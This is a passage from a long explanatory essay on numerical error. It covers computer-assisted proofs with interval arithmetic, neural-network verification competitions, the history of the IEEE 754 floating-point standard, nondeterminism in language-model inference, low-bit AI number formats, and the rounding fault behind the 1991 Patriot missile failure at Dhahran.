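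Tucker took a flat section through the figure and used small rectangles to cover the region where trajectories cross it. His program followed each rectangle with interval bounds until it returned to the section, splitting it whenever it grew too large. The bounds would have become useless over a long run, but each rectangle had to make only one trip. The program checked that every rectangle landed back inside the region and that the flow had stretched it enough. These finitely many checks imply that trajectories stay in the region and keep separating forever. Trajectories near the origin slow down too much for this method, so Tucker handled a small neighbourhood of it with a separate analysis.

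Many recent proofs about differential equations also start from an ordinary numerical calculation and finish with interval bounds. *Computer-assisted proofs of periodic solutions of state-dependent delay equations beyond perturbative regimes* (2026) proves that an exact solution lies within 2.06 × 10⁻⁷ of a computed one. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) proves that infinitely many solutions of a standard generalised kind to the equations of fluid flow can start from the same initial state, so the equations do not always determine what happens next.

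Dahne and Šverák proved a similar result for a simpler equation, and their proof shows how overestimation builds up. They had to compute three objects in turn, each from the enclosures of the one before. For the first, the interval Newton test fixed one parameter to about 11 digits. For the second, the enclosure of another parameter ran from −1,184.6 to −1,058.6. By the third, an eigenvalue, the bounds were too loose for the test to work. They instead counted the zeros of a function inside a small square by counting how many times the function circles zero as its input goes once around the boundary. They cut the boundary into 512 pieces, and even loose bounds on each piece were enough to show that the function circles zero exactly once, so the square contains exactly one zero.

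In another well-known result, Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved that an idealised fluid in a cylinder, starting from smooth motion, can develop a singularity in finite time. *Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates in a computer-assisted proof* (2026) restates the theorem. A mathematician named Zhang then found two quantities in the published data that differed by about 10⁻⁵ at one grid point, where he expected agreement to 10⁻⁷. Chen and Hou replied in *A clarification on the distinction between nonlocal error and profile residual error* (2026) that this was the raw error in solving for the velocity. The proof uses a different error, in which the raw one is multiplied by factors that are about 0.00003 or less at a point so far from the centre. Their reply seems convincing. The exchange also shows that readers of such a proof can disagree about what a number means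 even when they agree on its value.

### Checking solutions that AI has found

Neural networks are good at finding approximate solutions to equations, and training can make their residuals very small. Those residuals are usually measured in floating-point arithmetic and only at sample points, so they provide little evidence of how well the network satisfies the equation between those points.

*Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision* (Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster, 2026) applies interval arithmetic to a steep water wave shaped by gravity and surface tension. The team used small neural networks to find the wave, then converted it into a fixed sum of cosines with up to 150 oscillations per period, so the proof did not depend on the networks. At sample points, the residual, which measures how far the sum is from satisfying the wave equations,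 was around 10⁻¹⁴. Interval arithmetic proved that it is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere, including between those points. Lean, a proof assistant, checked the deductions from the interval bounds to the final theorem, but not the bounds themselves.

A language model helped write much of the interval code and the Lean proof. The team argues that this does not weaken the result, because the proof depends on the interval bounds and the Lean kernel. That seems right for the Lean part. The interval code is harder to judge, since it has hundreds of lines, Lean does not rerun it, and a mistake could produce a false bound.

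The theorem also does not prove that a real solution lies nearby. As with linear equations, a small residual does not guarantee a small error unless the problem is well conditioned. To prove this, Shavit and colleagues would need to bound both the inverse of the linearised equation and the nonlinear terms. The bound on the inverse plays the role of the condition number.

Other candidates found with AI are further from proof. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, used a neural network to find a candidate singularity in a fluid that fills all of space. A companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (2026), describes the bounds that would still have to be certified with interval arithmetic.

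All these proofs depend on assumptions about the machine. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) gives an unusually clear list of them: every basic operation rounds correctly, the computer performs the operations in the stated order without merging any, and the hardware is reliable. A compiler setting that reorders sums for speed could therefore invalidate a proof. *Directed Wada cascade in systems with discrete scale invariance* (2026) notes that its code has not been formally verified, so its certificates are only as reliable as the program that produced them.

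### Bounds on what a neural network can output

Intervals can also bound the network's outputs. Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Both are easy to apply to intervals, so a program can start with a range of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given one, and compute a range for each output. If the lower bound of the "stop sign" score is above the upper bound of every other score, the network classifies every image in that range as a stop sign.

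Dependency also makes the bounds on neural networks too wide. For example, a tiny network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for x in [0, 1]. Each ReLU has the range [0, 1], so plain intervals give [−1, 1], but the output only rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0. The best verifiers therefore bound each neuron by linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the dependency, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are still too wide. Splitting the example at x = 0.5 makes the bounds exact, because the output is x on one side and 1 − x on the other.

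An annual competition measures how far these methods reach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. A few of the networks give an idea of the range:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs |
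|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Classifying images (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the report lists no incorrect results for it.

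These figures need some care because the competing teams vote on which sets of problems make up the main track, and the winning team proposed several of those sets. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Some problems for the largest network allow only one pixel to change, while the transformers have only two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. The largest open language models have around a trillion parameters, thousands of times as many as VGG-16, and the properties people want from them seldom concern a small box of inputs.

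Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. In one benchmark, an image classifier trained to allow proofs classified 84% of a standard set of small images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify 66% against changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. For a network trained to resist changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and another tool did so 955 times because of a late bug. Rounding complicates the judging, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs in floating point. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules fixed this, but Ladner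 and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still depend on how the software runs the network.

### Why most programs still don't use intervals

Replacing every number in an existing program with an interval usually gives disappointingly wide bounds. In elimination, for instance, intervals allow for the worst case at every subtraction, so their widths tend to grow exponentially with the number of equations. Hotelling feared that the actual errors would grow similarly, but they are normally far smaller than the interval widths.

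A better method is to solve the equations in ordinary arithmetic and use intervals only to check the answer. In the earlier example of two nearly parallel lines, the wrong answer (2, 0) left residuals of 0 and 0.0001. Multiplying these by the inverse matrix gives a correction of (−1, 1), which reveals the error and, when added to the wrong answer, gives the true solution, (1, 1). With an approximate inverse and outward rounding, the same calculation gives a guaranteed bound on the error for any system that is not too ill-conditioned. But this check takes several times as much work as solving the equations, and most users are content with a small backward error.

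Programmers also need to learn new methods. According to *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?*, programming languages give them poor access to the hardware features that rounding analysis needs. The paper also warns that no automatic scheme is foolproof and that only two or three are worth trying.

For a long time, interval packages disagreed about awkward cases, such as division by an interval that contains 0. The IEEE 1788 standard of 2015 settled these questions by defining what an interval is, which operations a package must provide, and what each operation must return. Under its rules, [1, 2] ÷ [0, 1] is [1, ∞).

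The standard also lets each interval carry a label, called a decoration, that records whether every step so far was defined and continuous. This prevents one kind of false proof. Take the equation x = √x − 2 and the interval [−4, 4]. The standard's square root ignores negative inputs, so √x lies in [0, 2] and √x − 2 lies in [−2, 0], strictly inside [−4, 4]. A program that applied the fixed-point test without checking the decoration would report a solution, but the equation has none. The decoration shows that the square root was undefined on part of the interval, so the test does not apply.

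## The IEEE 754 floating-point standard

Error bounds and interval enclosures hold only if the machine rounds in a known way. Until the 1980s programmers often couldn't count on this, because every manufacturer had its own floating-point arithmetic. IEEE 754, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers adopted in 1985, specifies how computers store floating-point numbers and what each basic operation must return. Nearly all general-purpose processors now follow it.

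### Arithmetic before 1985

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, the successor to its 7094 mainframe. The new machine's single precision had as few as 21 significant bits, compared with 27 on the 7094, so programmers switched to double precision. This was nominally better than the 7094's double precision, but it lacked a guard digit, according to *Historical Perspective and Further Reading*, part of a textbook on computer design. A guard digit is an extra digit that a machine carries during an operation and rounds away at the end.

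A four-digit decimal machine shows why the guard digit matters. To subtract 0.9999 from 1.000, the machine lines up the decimal points, which pushes the last 9 into a fifth column. Without a guard digit, it drops that 9 and calculates 1.000 − 0.999 = 0.001, ten times the correct answer of 0.0001. The relative error is 900%, which violates the usual assumption that each operation has a relative error no larger than the unit roundoff. On the System/360, the missing digit also made 1.0 × x differ from x, because the multiplication dropped the last hexadecimal digit of x.

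A committee of IBM's customers asked for changes, and by 1968 IBM had added guard digits to machines already in the field, at considerable expense.

On the CDC 6600, a supercomputer designed by Seymour Cray, the adder examined the first 13 bits of a number to decide whether it was zero, but the multiplier and divider examined only 12. As a result, the divider treated some tiny nonzero numbers as zero. A program could check that x was not zero, divide by x, and still stop with a division-by-zero error. Programmers learned to test 1.0 × x instead of x. On later machines from Cray's company, that fix could fail because multiplying a very large x by 1.0 could overflow.

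Programs meant to run on many machines had to work around all such quirks. Partly for this reason, Linpack and Eispack, two widely used packages for matrix calculations, cost over a hundred dollars per line of code.

### The wing that stalled in both precisions

In the early 1960s a graduate student in Toronto used an IBM 7090 to simulate aircraft wings for short takeoffs and landings. His simulations showed an abrupt stall, which makes a wing hard to control. He repeated many of the calculations in double precision to rule out rounding error, got much the same results, and gave up on the design.

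William Kahan, a mathematician at the university, had meanwhile written a more accurate replacement for IBM's logarithm program. When he reran the student's single-precision calculations with it, the wing stalled gradually. The student liked this answer but didn't believe it, since it contradicted his double-precision results. A few days later a new version of IBM's double-precision software arrived, and the single- and double-precision results agreed again, this time on a gradual stall. The student built the wings, and they behaved as predicted.

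In 1963 the university replaced the 7090 with a 7094, and the abrupt stall came back, but only in double precision. Neither the 7094's double-precision hardware nor the old 7090 software had a guard digit. The student got around this by writing (0.5 − x) + 0.5 instead of 1.0 − x. On the four-digit machine with x = 0.9999, this gives −0.4999 + 0.5 = 0.0001, which is correct because no digit has to move into a fifth column.

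The single-precision error came from an inaccurate logarithm and the double-precision error from inaccurate subtraction, yet both produced the same false stall. Agreement between two calculations is therefore weak evidence that either is correct, unless there is reason to think errors would have made them disagree. Unlike Rump's deliberately misleading expression, the student's calculation was ordinary engineering, and he had checked it more carefully than most people would.

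### What the standard fixes

Kahan (1997), in *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754*, gives the sizes of the two main formats:

| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | Decimal digits | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 32 | 24 | 6–9 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Double | 64 | 53 | 15–17 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

The most important rule is correct rounding. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, the machine must return the exact result, rounded once. Two machines that follow the standard must therefore agree to the last bit on the result of each of these operations.

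Programmers can choose among four rounding modes: to nearest, toward zero, up and down. The last two exist mainly for interval arithmetic. Rounding to nearest is the default, and when the exact result lies halfway between two numbers, the machine picks the one whose last digit is even. Kahan points out that this rule prevents drift. Suppose a program on a four-digit decimal machine starts with x = 1.000 and repeatedly adds and then subtracts 0.5555. If halfway cases always round up, 1.5555 becomes 1.556, and subtracting gives 1.0005, which becomes 1.001. The next repetition gives 1.002, and x keeps rising. With rounding to even, 1.0005 becomes 1.000, so x returns to its starting value each time.

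The standard also covers operations with no ordinary answer. Dividing 3 by 0 gives infinity. Expressions such as 0/0, infinity minus infinity and the square root of a negative number give NaN, short for "not a number". Most calculations that use a NaN produce another NaN, so the problem usually shows up in the final answer.

A machine must also raise a flag for each of five exceptions: invalid operation, division by zero, overflow, underflow and inexact result. A flag stays up until the program clears it, so one test at the end of a long calculation can show whether any of these exceptions occurred. In *Analysis of Proposals for the Floating-Point Standard*, Cody describes a use for the inexact flag. If a program does whole-number arithmetic in floating point and the flag is still down at the end, no rounding occurred, so the results are exact.

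Few programmers use the standard's exception flags. Kahan complained in 1997 that languages and compilers supported them poorly, so hardly anyone knew about them or asked for them. He told Woehr (1997), in *A Conversation with William Kahan*, that Microsoft's C compiler cleared the invalid-operation flag after every statement, before a program could read it.

### Theorems about rounded arithmetic

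Because the rules are exact, people can prove that some calculations have no rounding error. For example, x − y is exact whenever x/y lies between 1/2 and 2.

To see why, suppose x and y are positive and x is at least y but at most 2y. Let u be one unit in the last place of y. On a four-digit machine, y is a whole number of u's, at most 9,999. Since x is at least as large as y, its last place is worth at least u, so x is also a whole number of u's, and so is x − y. Because x is at most 2y, x − y is at most y, and so at most 9,999 u's. The exact difference fits in four digits, so a machine that rounds correctly must return it. If y is larger than x, the same argument works with the two exchanged.

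The theorem applies to 1.000 − 0.9999, which the machine without a guard digit got wrong by a factor of ten. *Historical Perspective and Further Reading* notes that countless programs, mostly without their programmers knowing, had relied on the theorem for decades before anyone proved it.

Kahan's notes give a second example, the expression x/√(x² + y²), whose value always lies between −1 and 1. A computer makes five rounding errors in calculating it, and a bound on the size of each error is not enough to prove that the result stays in that range. Under IEEE 754 the computed value always stays in range, barring overflow, underflow or division by zero, and the proof is easy. On a Cray Y-MP, it could come out slightly above 1. A program that then took the arccosine, which is undefined above 1, would fail, and few users could have guessed why.

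### Intel's chip and the dispute over tiny numbers

In 1976 Intel was planning a floating-point chip, later sold as the 8087, and John Palmer, who managed the project, hired Kahan as a consultant. Kahan first suggested copying the arithmetic of an existing machine, such as IBM's or the VAX made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Palmer wanted something better because he expected a mass market. He was so sure of the demand that he offered to give up his salary in exchange for a dollar on every chip sold above Intel's forecast, but Intel turned him down. Most people who wrote programs for a mass-market chip would never study error analysis, so Kahan wanted arithmetic that made their programs more likely to work anyway.

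Rumours of the chip alarmed Intel's competitors. Around the same time, Robert Stewart, an engineer active in the IEEE, proposed a common standard, and a committee began meeting in November 1977. Kahan, his student Jerome Coonen and Harold Stone, a visiting professor, submitted a draft based on Intel's design. In a 1998 interview with Severance, Kahan said that CDC and Cray stayed away because they thought microprocessors didn't matter, and that IBM only sent observers. He thought the three companies could have destroyed the project if they had wanted to.

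The committee's longest argument was about underflow, which happens when a result is too small for the normal format. Most machines replaced such results with zero. Suppose the smallest normal number on a four-digit machine is 1.000 × 10⁻⁹⁹, and a program subtracts this from 1.005 × 10⁻⁹⁹. The difference, 0.005 × 10⁻⁹⁹, is too small, so the machine returns 0. A program that checks that x and y are different before dividing by x − y will still divide by zero.

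Kahan's draft proposed gradual underflow, which allows leading zeros at the bottom of the range, so the machine can store 0.005 × 10⁻⁹⁹ as it is. These numbers, now called subnormal, have fewer significant digits but fill the gap around zero. With them, x − y is 0 only when x equals y. The theorem about exact subtraction also depends on them, because a very small difference might not be storable otherwise.

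Opponents thought gradual underflow was too complicated for ordinary users, likely to be misused, and too expensive to build. Two of them, Robert Fraley and Stephen Walther, gave an example that Cody discusses. If X is three quarters of the smallest normal number, a machine using the draft's default settings would signal a problem when multiplying X by 5 or by 8, but not by 6. Supporters replied that, of the three products, only 6X had an error no worse than ordinary rounding. That answer was unlikely to satisfy a puzzled user, and the committee eventually dropped the warning mode that produced these signals.

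Cody thought each side could produce such examples forever, and the committee should choose whatever worked best in common situations. He favoured gradual underflow because it never makes a previously successful method fail. His own example was (Y − X) + X, where Y − X underflows. Gradual underflow returns the correct answer, Y, while replacing the difference with zero returns X.

In *Underflow and the Reliability of Numerical Software*, Demmel tested the claim on eleven kinds of calculation, including elimination and finding the roots of polynomials. He found that for many simple programs, gradual underflow did no more harm than rounding as long as the inputs were normal numbers. When tiny results were replaced with zero instead, the inputs in double precision had to be at least 10⁻²⁹² rather than 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, a factor of about 10¹⁶ larger. Few calculations come near either limit, so in practice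 gradual underflow helps mainly by preventing rare and baffling bugs.

Demmel's paper summarised work by several committee participants, including Kahan and Coonen, so it was hardly neutral. But DEC, the main opponent, had commissioned its own study from G. W. Stewart, a leading error analyst, who reported in 1981 that gradual underflow was, on balance, the right choice. The objection to the draft's hardware demands had also weakened. After a DEC engineer said that nobody could build fast hardware for the draft, a student named George Taylor showed the committee his design for a fast VAX circuit board that would implement it.

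The draft won a two-thirds majority, but official approval needed near unanimity and took until 1985. By then, Intel had released the 8087 (in 1980), and most microprocessor makers had adopted the draft. The worry about speed had some basis, since some later processors handle subnormal numbers slowly, and many have a faster mode that replaces them with zero.

### Same standard, different results

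The standard fixes the result of each operation, but a program's answer also depends on the order of the operations. In double precision,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Near 10¹⁶, double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds to the even one, 10¹⁶.

Compilers may choose the order of operations, and they can also change results by using an instruction, available on many processors, that calculates ab + c with one rounding instead of two. This is usually more accurate, but it can break the symmetry between two equal products. Multiplying a + bi by a − bi should give a real number, because the imaginary part is ba − ab. If the machine rounds only one of these products before subtracting, a small imaginary part can remain.

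Intel's early chips also did their arithmetic in 80-bit registers and rounded the results when storing them in memory. Kahan told Woehr about a student whose plasma simulation tested whether a particle's position x had reached a barrier at j. The test used the 80-bit value of x, which was slightly below j. Storing x in memory then rounded it up to exactly j, a value the test was supposed to have excluded.

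Hough (2019) writes in *The IEEE Standard 754* that the freedom allowed by the 1985 version did more harm than its drafters expected. The 2019 revision offers some help by defining an addition that returns both the rounded sum and the exact error. On a four-digit machine, 1000 + 0.4 would give 1000 and 0.4, so nothing is lost. Programmers can use this operation to write sums that give the same result in any order, but the standard only recommends it, so manufacturers can leave it out.

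The 1985 standard also left out functions such as sine, logarithm and exponential, and later versions only recommend correct rounding for them. Rounding these functions correctly is difficult because it may not be obvious how many digits to calculate first. If a program has to round a logarithm to four digits and calculates it as 1.234500000, give or take one in the last place, the correct result could be either 1.234 or 1.235, and the program must calculate more digits to settle which.

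A computer can test a single-precision function on every possible input, because there are only about four billion. Double precision has about 10¹⁹, so people have had to search mathematically for the inputs that are hardest to round, which may require more than 30 correct digits before rounding. The CORE-MATH project at Inria, a French research institute, has written correctly rounded versions of many common functions. In 2025 the GNU C library, which most Linux systems use, adopted many of the single-precision ones. Programs that use other libraries can still get slightly different sines and logarithms.

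### Language models that give different answers

The order of additions now affects AI systems that many people use. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for each possible next token. At a setting called temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer each time, but in practice the answers often differ.

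Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 test in which a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Models usually calculate in low precision, where the order of additions matters more. The bfloat16 format has only 8 significant bits, and the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The total is 1.0078 if the machine adds the small numbers first and 1 if it doesn't. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error like this can reverse their order, and the rest of the output may change.

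Yuan and colleagues attributed the varying order of addition to the way a graphics processor schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees and has strong evidence. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor, the results were identical to the last bit. It attributes the variation to the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When a batch has many requests, each processor core can add up one request's numbers by itself. When it has few, the server splits a sum among several cores to keep them busy and then combines the parts, which changes the order. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so their requests can affect the answer to one person's question.

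Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and 0 in single precision. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point in bfloat16 and 0.1 in single precision. The order of additions can still vary in single precision, but the rounding errors are so small that they rarely change which token the model ranks first.

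A more complete fix is to add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But in a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the method for SGLang, a popular program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing a reproducible answer could slow its whole batch of 11 by 56%.

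Later methods slow the server less. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding batches to a fixed shape so that the server can keep using most of its fast routines. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast routines already add in a fixed order, and that the results vary because the server chooses among them according to the batch. Their system makes that choice in advance for each kind of workload. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary servers, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the servers' own reproducible modes.

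Xin and colleagues also measured how much server load changes models' answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. One model's wording changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Another's wording changed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Overall accuracy hardly changed, staying between 93.7% and 94.0% for the first model. The effect therefore matters little when comparing average scores on a large test, but it can prevent someone from reproducing a particular answer.

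The effect can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates a model's answers and another recalculates their probabilities to adjust the model. If the two programs round differently, the recalculated probabilities differ from those used to generate the answers. Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe already known to be unstable, and the model's average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44. When the two programs matched bit for bit, it rose to 0.84. Thinking Machines Lab found that a standard statistical correction also kept its training run stable without an exact match.

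When answers are reproducible, anyone with the same model, hardware and settings can do a simple audit by rerunning a request and comparing every bit. The comparison is good evidence about whether the operator ran the model it claimed to run, but it doesn't show that the answer is right, since a rerun also reproduces errors. The audit fails if the auditor spreads the model over a different number of processors, unless the routines also fix the order of additions between processors.

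### Formats with eight bits or fewer

IEEE 754 has no format smaller than 16 bits, but AI companies increasingly use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers because they save memory and time. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group, published specifications for several such formats, and an IEEE working group called P3109 has been drafting a standard for machine-learning arithmetic.

An 8-bit format has so few bits that designers have to leave out features that larger formats include. One such format has no infinities, which frees bit patterns for ordinary numbers and raises its largest value to 448. Depending on a setting, anything larger becomes either 448 or NaN.

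The 4-bit format has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover a useful range, each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-2 scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 600, the usual scale is 128. The machine then stores 600 as 4 × 128 = 512, and a 1 in the same block becomes 0.

Wilkinson had used a similar scheme for matrices by 1951, with one scale factor for a whole array. Programmers largely abandoned it when floating-point hardware arrived, because a single large number made all the others lose some of their digits. Neural networks seem to tolerate this loss much better than most scientific calculations, and Hough notes that some AI applications gain more accuracy from processing more data than from carrying more digits.

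The 2023 specification for shared scales lets manufacturers choose the order of additions when multiplying blocks, so two chips that follow it can return different results. Scale factors can also make one user's answer depend on another's request. Xin and colleagues warn that some servers choose a single scale for all the numbers in a batch, so a large value in one request can change the rounding in all the other requests.

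## The Patriot clock error

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. Alpha Battery, a Patriot missile-defense unit with a radar, a control computer and launchers, was guarding the nearby air base but never fired at the Scud. Investigators blamed the way its computer converted clock readings into seconds. The conversion was wrong by less than one part in a million, but the resulting timing error grew as the system ran, and it had been running for over 100 hours.

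The main public account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress. Its staff checked the Army's explanation against the computer's programs and individual machine instructions, so there is little doubt that the fault existed. The evidence that it caused this particular failure is slightly weaker, because nobody had recorded what the battery's radar did that night. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), Army investigators concluded that a software fault was the most likely reason, but that the exact reason would never be known for sure.

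### How the radar lost the missile

A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it picks up an object that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It then processes only the echoes from a region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms that it is a Scud. Otherwise, it treats the first detection as a false alarm (Saǧlam, *Deadly Round-Off Error*, 2016).

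At Dhahran the range gate was in the wrong place. Alpha Battery's crew were expecting the Scud because another unit had already tracked it as it passed overhead, but their screens showed nothing. Major Larry Hollars, the battalion commander, was watching a monitor in an underground bunker. He saw the missile come within about 20 miles of the air base and could tell that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking it.

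### A tenth of a second in binary

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. The count was a whole number, so it had no rounding error. To get seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1, which has no finite expansion in binary, just as 1/3 has none in decimal:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…

The computer's registers held 24 bits, which left 23 places after the binary point, and the program cut off the rest. Since 0.1 × 2²³ is 838,860.8, it stored 838,860/2²³ and lost the final 0.8. The stored number was therefore too small by

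0.8/2²³ ≈ 9.54 × 10⁻⁸

Each tick of the clock lost that many seconds. In 100 hours there are 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million ticks, so the total loss was

3,600,000 × 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift after different running times. The last column below is based on an Israeli observation that the gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours, which implies that the full gate was about 275 metres deep.

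| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

A 50% shift in the range gate puts the target at the gate's edge. Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system could not track a Scud beyond that point, which Alpha Battery had passed about 80 hours earlier.

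GAO's distances imply that a Scud travels at 2,000 metres a second, but elsewhere GAO gives its speed as 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 metres a second). At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which still seems far too large.

Rounding 0.1 to the nearest available number, instead of truncating it, would have given 838,861/2²³. This is too large by 0.2/2²³, a quarter of the original error, so the gate would have taken 80 hours to shift by half its depth. Rounding still would not have been enough at Dhahran. The error was the same on every tick, so it accumulated as the count grew.

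### Why the error should have been harmless

Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pointed out in July 1992 that this explanation, where most retellings stop, is incomplete. Tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on how long the system has been running. If the program converts both clock readings in the same way, both are low by almost the same amount, and subtracting one from the other nearly cancels the error.

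Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* why the clock error had not disappeared. The tracking software was about 20 years old, and programmers had modified it several times to cope with ballistic missiles. One modification added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately, but the programmers did not call it in all of the about half a dozen places that needed it, so the computer sometimes subtracted a time converted by the old method from one converted by the new method.

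Suppose two pulses are exactly one second apart, and the first comes 100 hours after start-up. The possible results are:

| Conversion | First pulse (seconds) | Second pulse (seconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 |
| New method for both | 360,000.0000 | 360,001.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Old for the first, new for the second | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 |

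Using the old method throughout makes the time difference too small by about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves 2 millimetres. Mixing the old and new methods puts the predicted position 687 metres too far along. Although the new subroutine was more accurate than the code it replaced, the system would have tracked better without it.

The effect was so large because subtracting two nearly equal numbers is ill-conditioned. An error of about one part in a million in a reading of 360,000 seconds became a 34% error in a one-second interval. A programmer who knew only that each converted time was accurate to six digits would have seen no reason to worry.

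Skeel doesn't name his source for the half-finished modification, and the GAO report doesn't mention it. But the Israeli observation supports him, because if the errors had been cancelling, the gate would have moved only a few millimetres after 8 hours, too little for anyone to notice.

The fault would also have been hard to find by testing. The subroutine worked correctly on its own, and a trial of the whole system soon after start-up would have shown a shift of only a few metres. Testers would have had to leave the system running for many hours and then track a fast target. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to make sure that long running times caused no other problems.

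A simpler design would have avoided the problem by subtracting the whole-number clock counts first and then multiplying the difference by 0.1. For pulses one second apart, the program would have converted a count of 10 instead of two counts of about 3.6 million, and either conversion method would have been accurate enough.

Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, asked on a safety mailing list why the computer needed the time since start-up at all to aim at a missile. Ladkin (2015) took up this question in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* and identified two mistakes, a poor representation of time and a poor choice of which time to use. Correcting either would have prevented the failure. He found no formal reason to call either the more important cause, and thought that such a ranking had to come from the standards of software engineering.

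### Fourteen days of warning

The Patriot's designers intended it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in permanent positions and used them against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. Both changes made the clock error more serious, because the shift in the gate is proportional to the target's speed and to the system's running time. This failure involved at least three of the five sources of error in machine results: rounding, a design fault and use outside the intended conditions.

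Running a battery for 100 hours may not have broken any rule. As Ladkin notes, GAO describes what people expected but does not mention whether the system's requirements set a maximum running time.

Data from Israel gave the Army a chance to find the problem in time. Patriots had no built-in data recorders, and US commanders chose not to use portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. The fear was reasonable in the middle of a war, but the decision left the Army with little information about how its own batteries were performing. Israeli commanders did attach recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received their data, which showed the 20% shift after 8 hours.

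The office's staff confirmed the loss of accuracy and corrected the software. They released the new version on 16 February, only five days after receiving the data. But they thought the Israeli case was unusual, because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They also never used the data to work out when tracking would fail. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, the calculation takes one line:

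8 hours × 50% ÷ 20% = 20 hours

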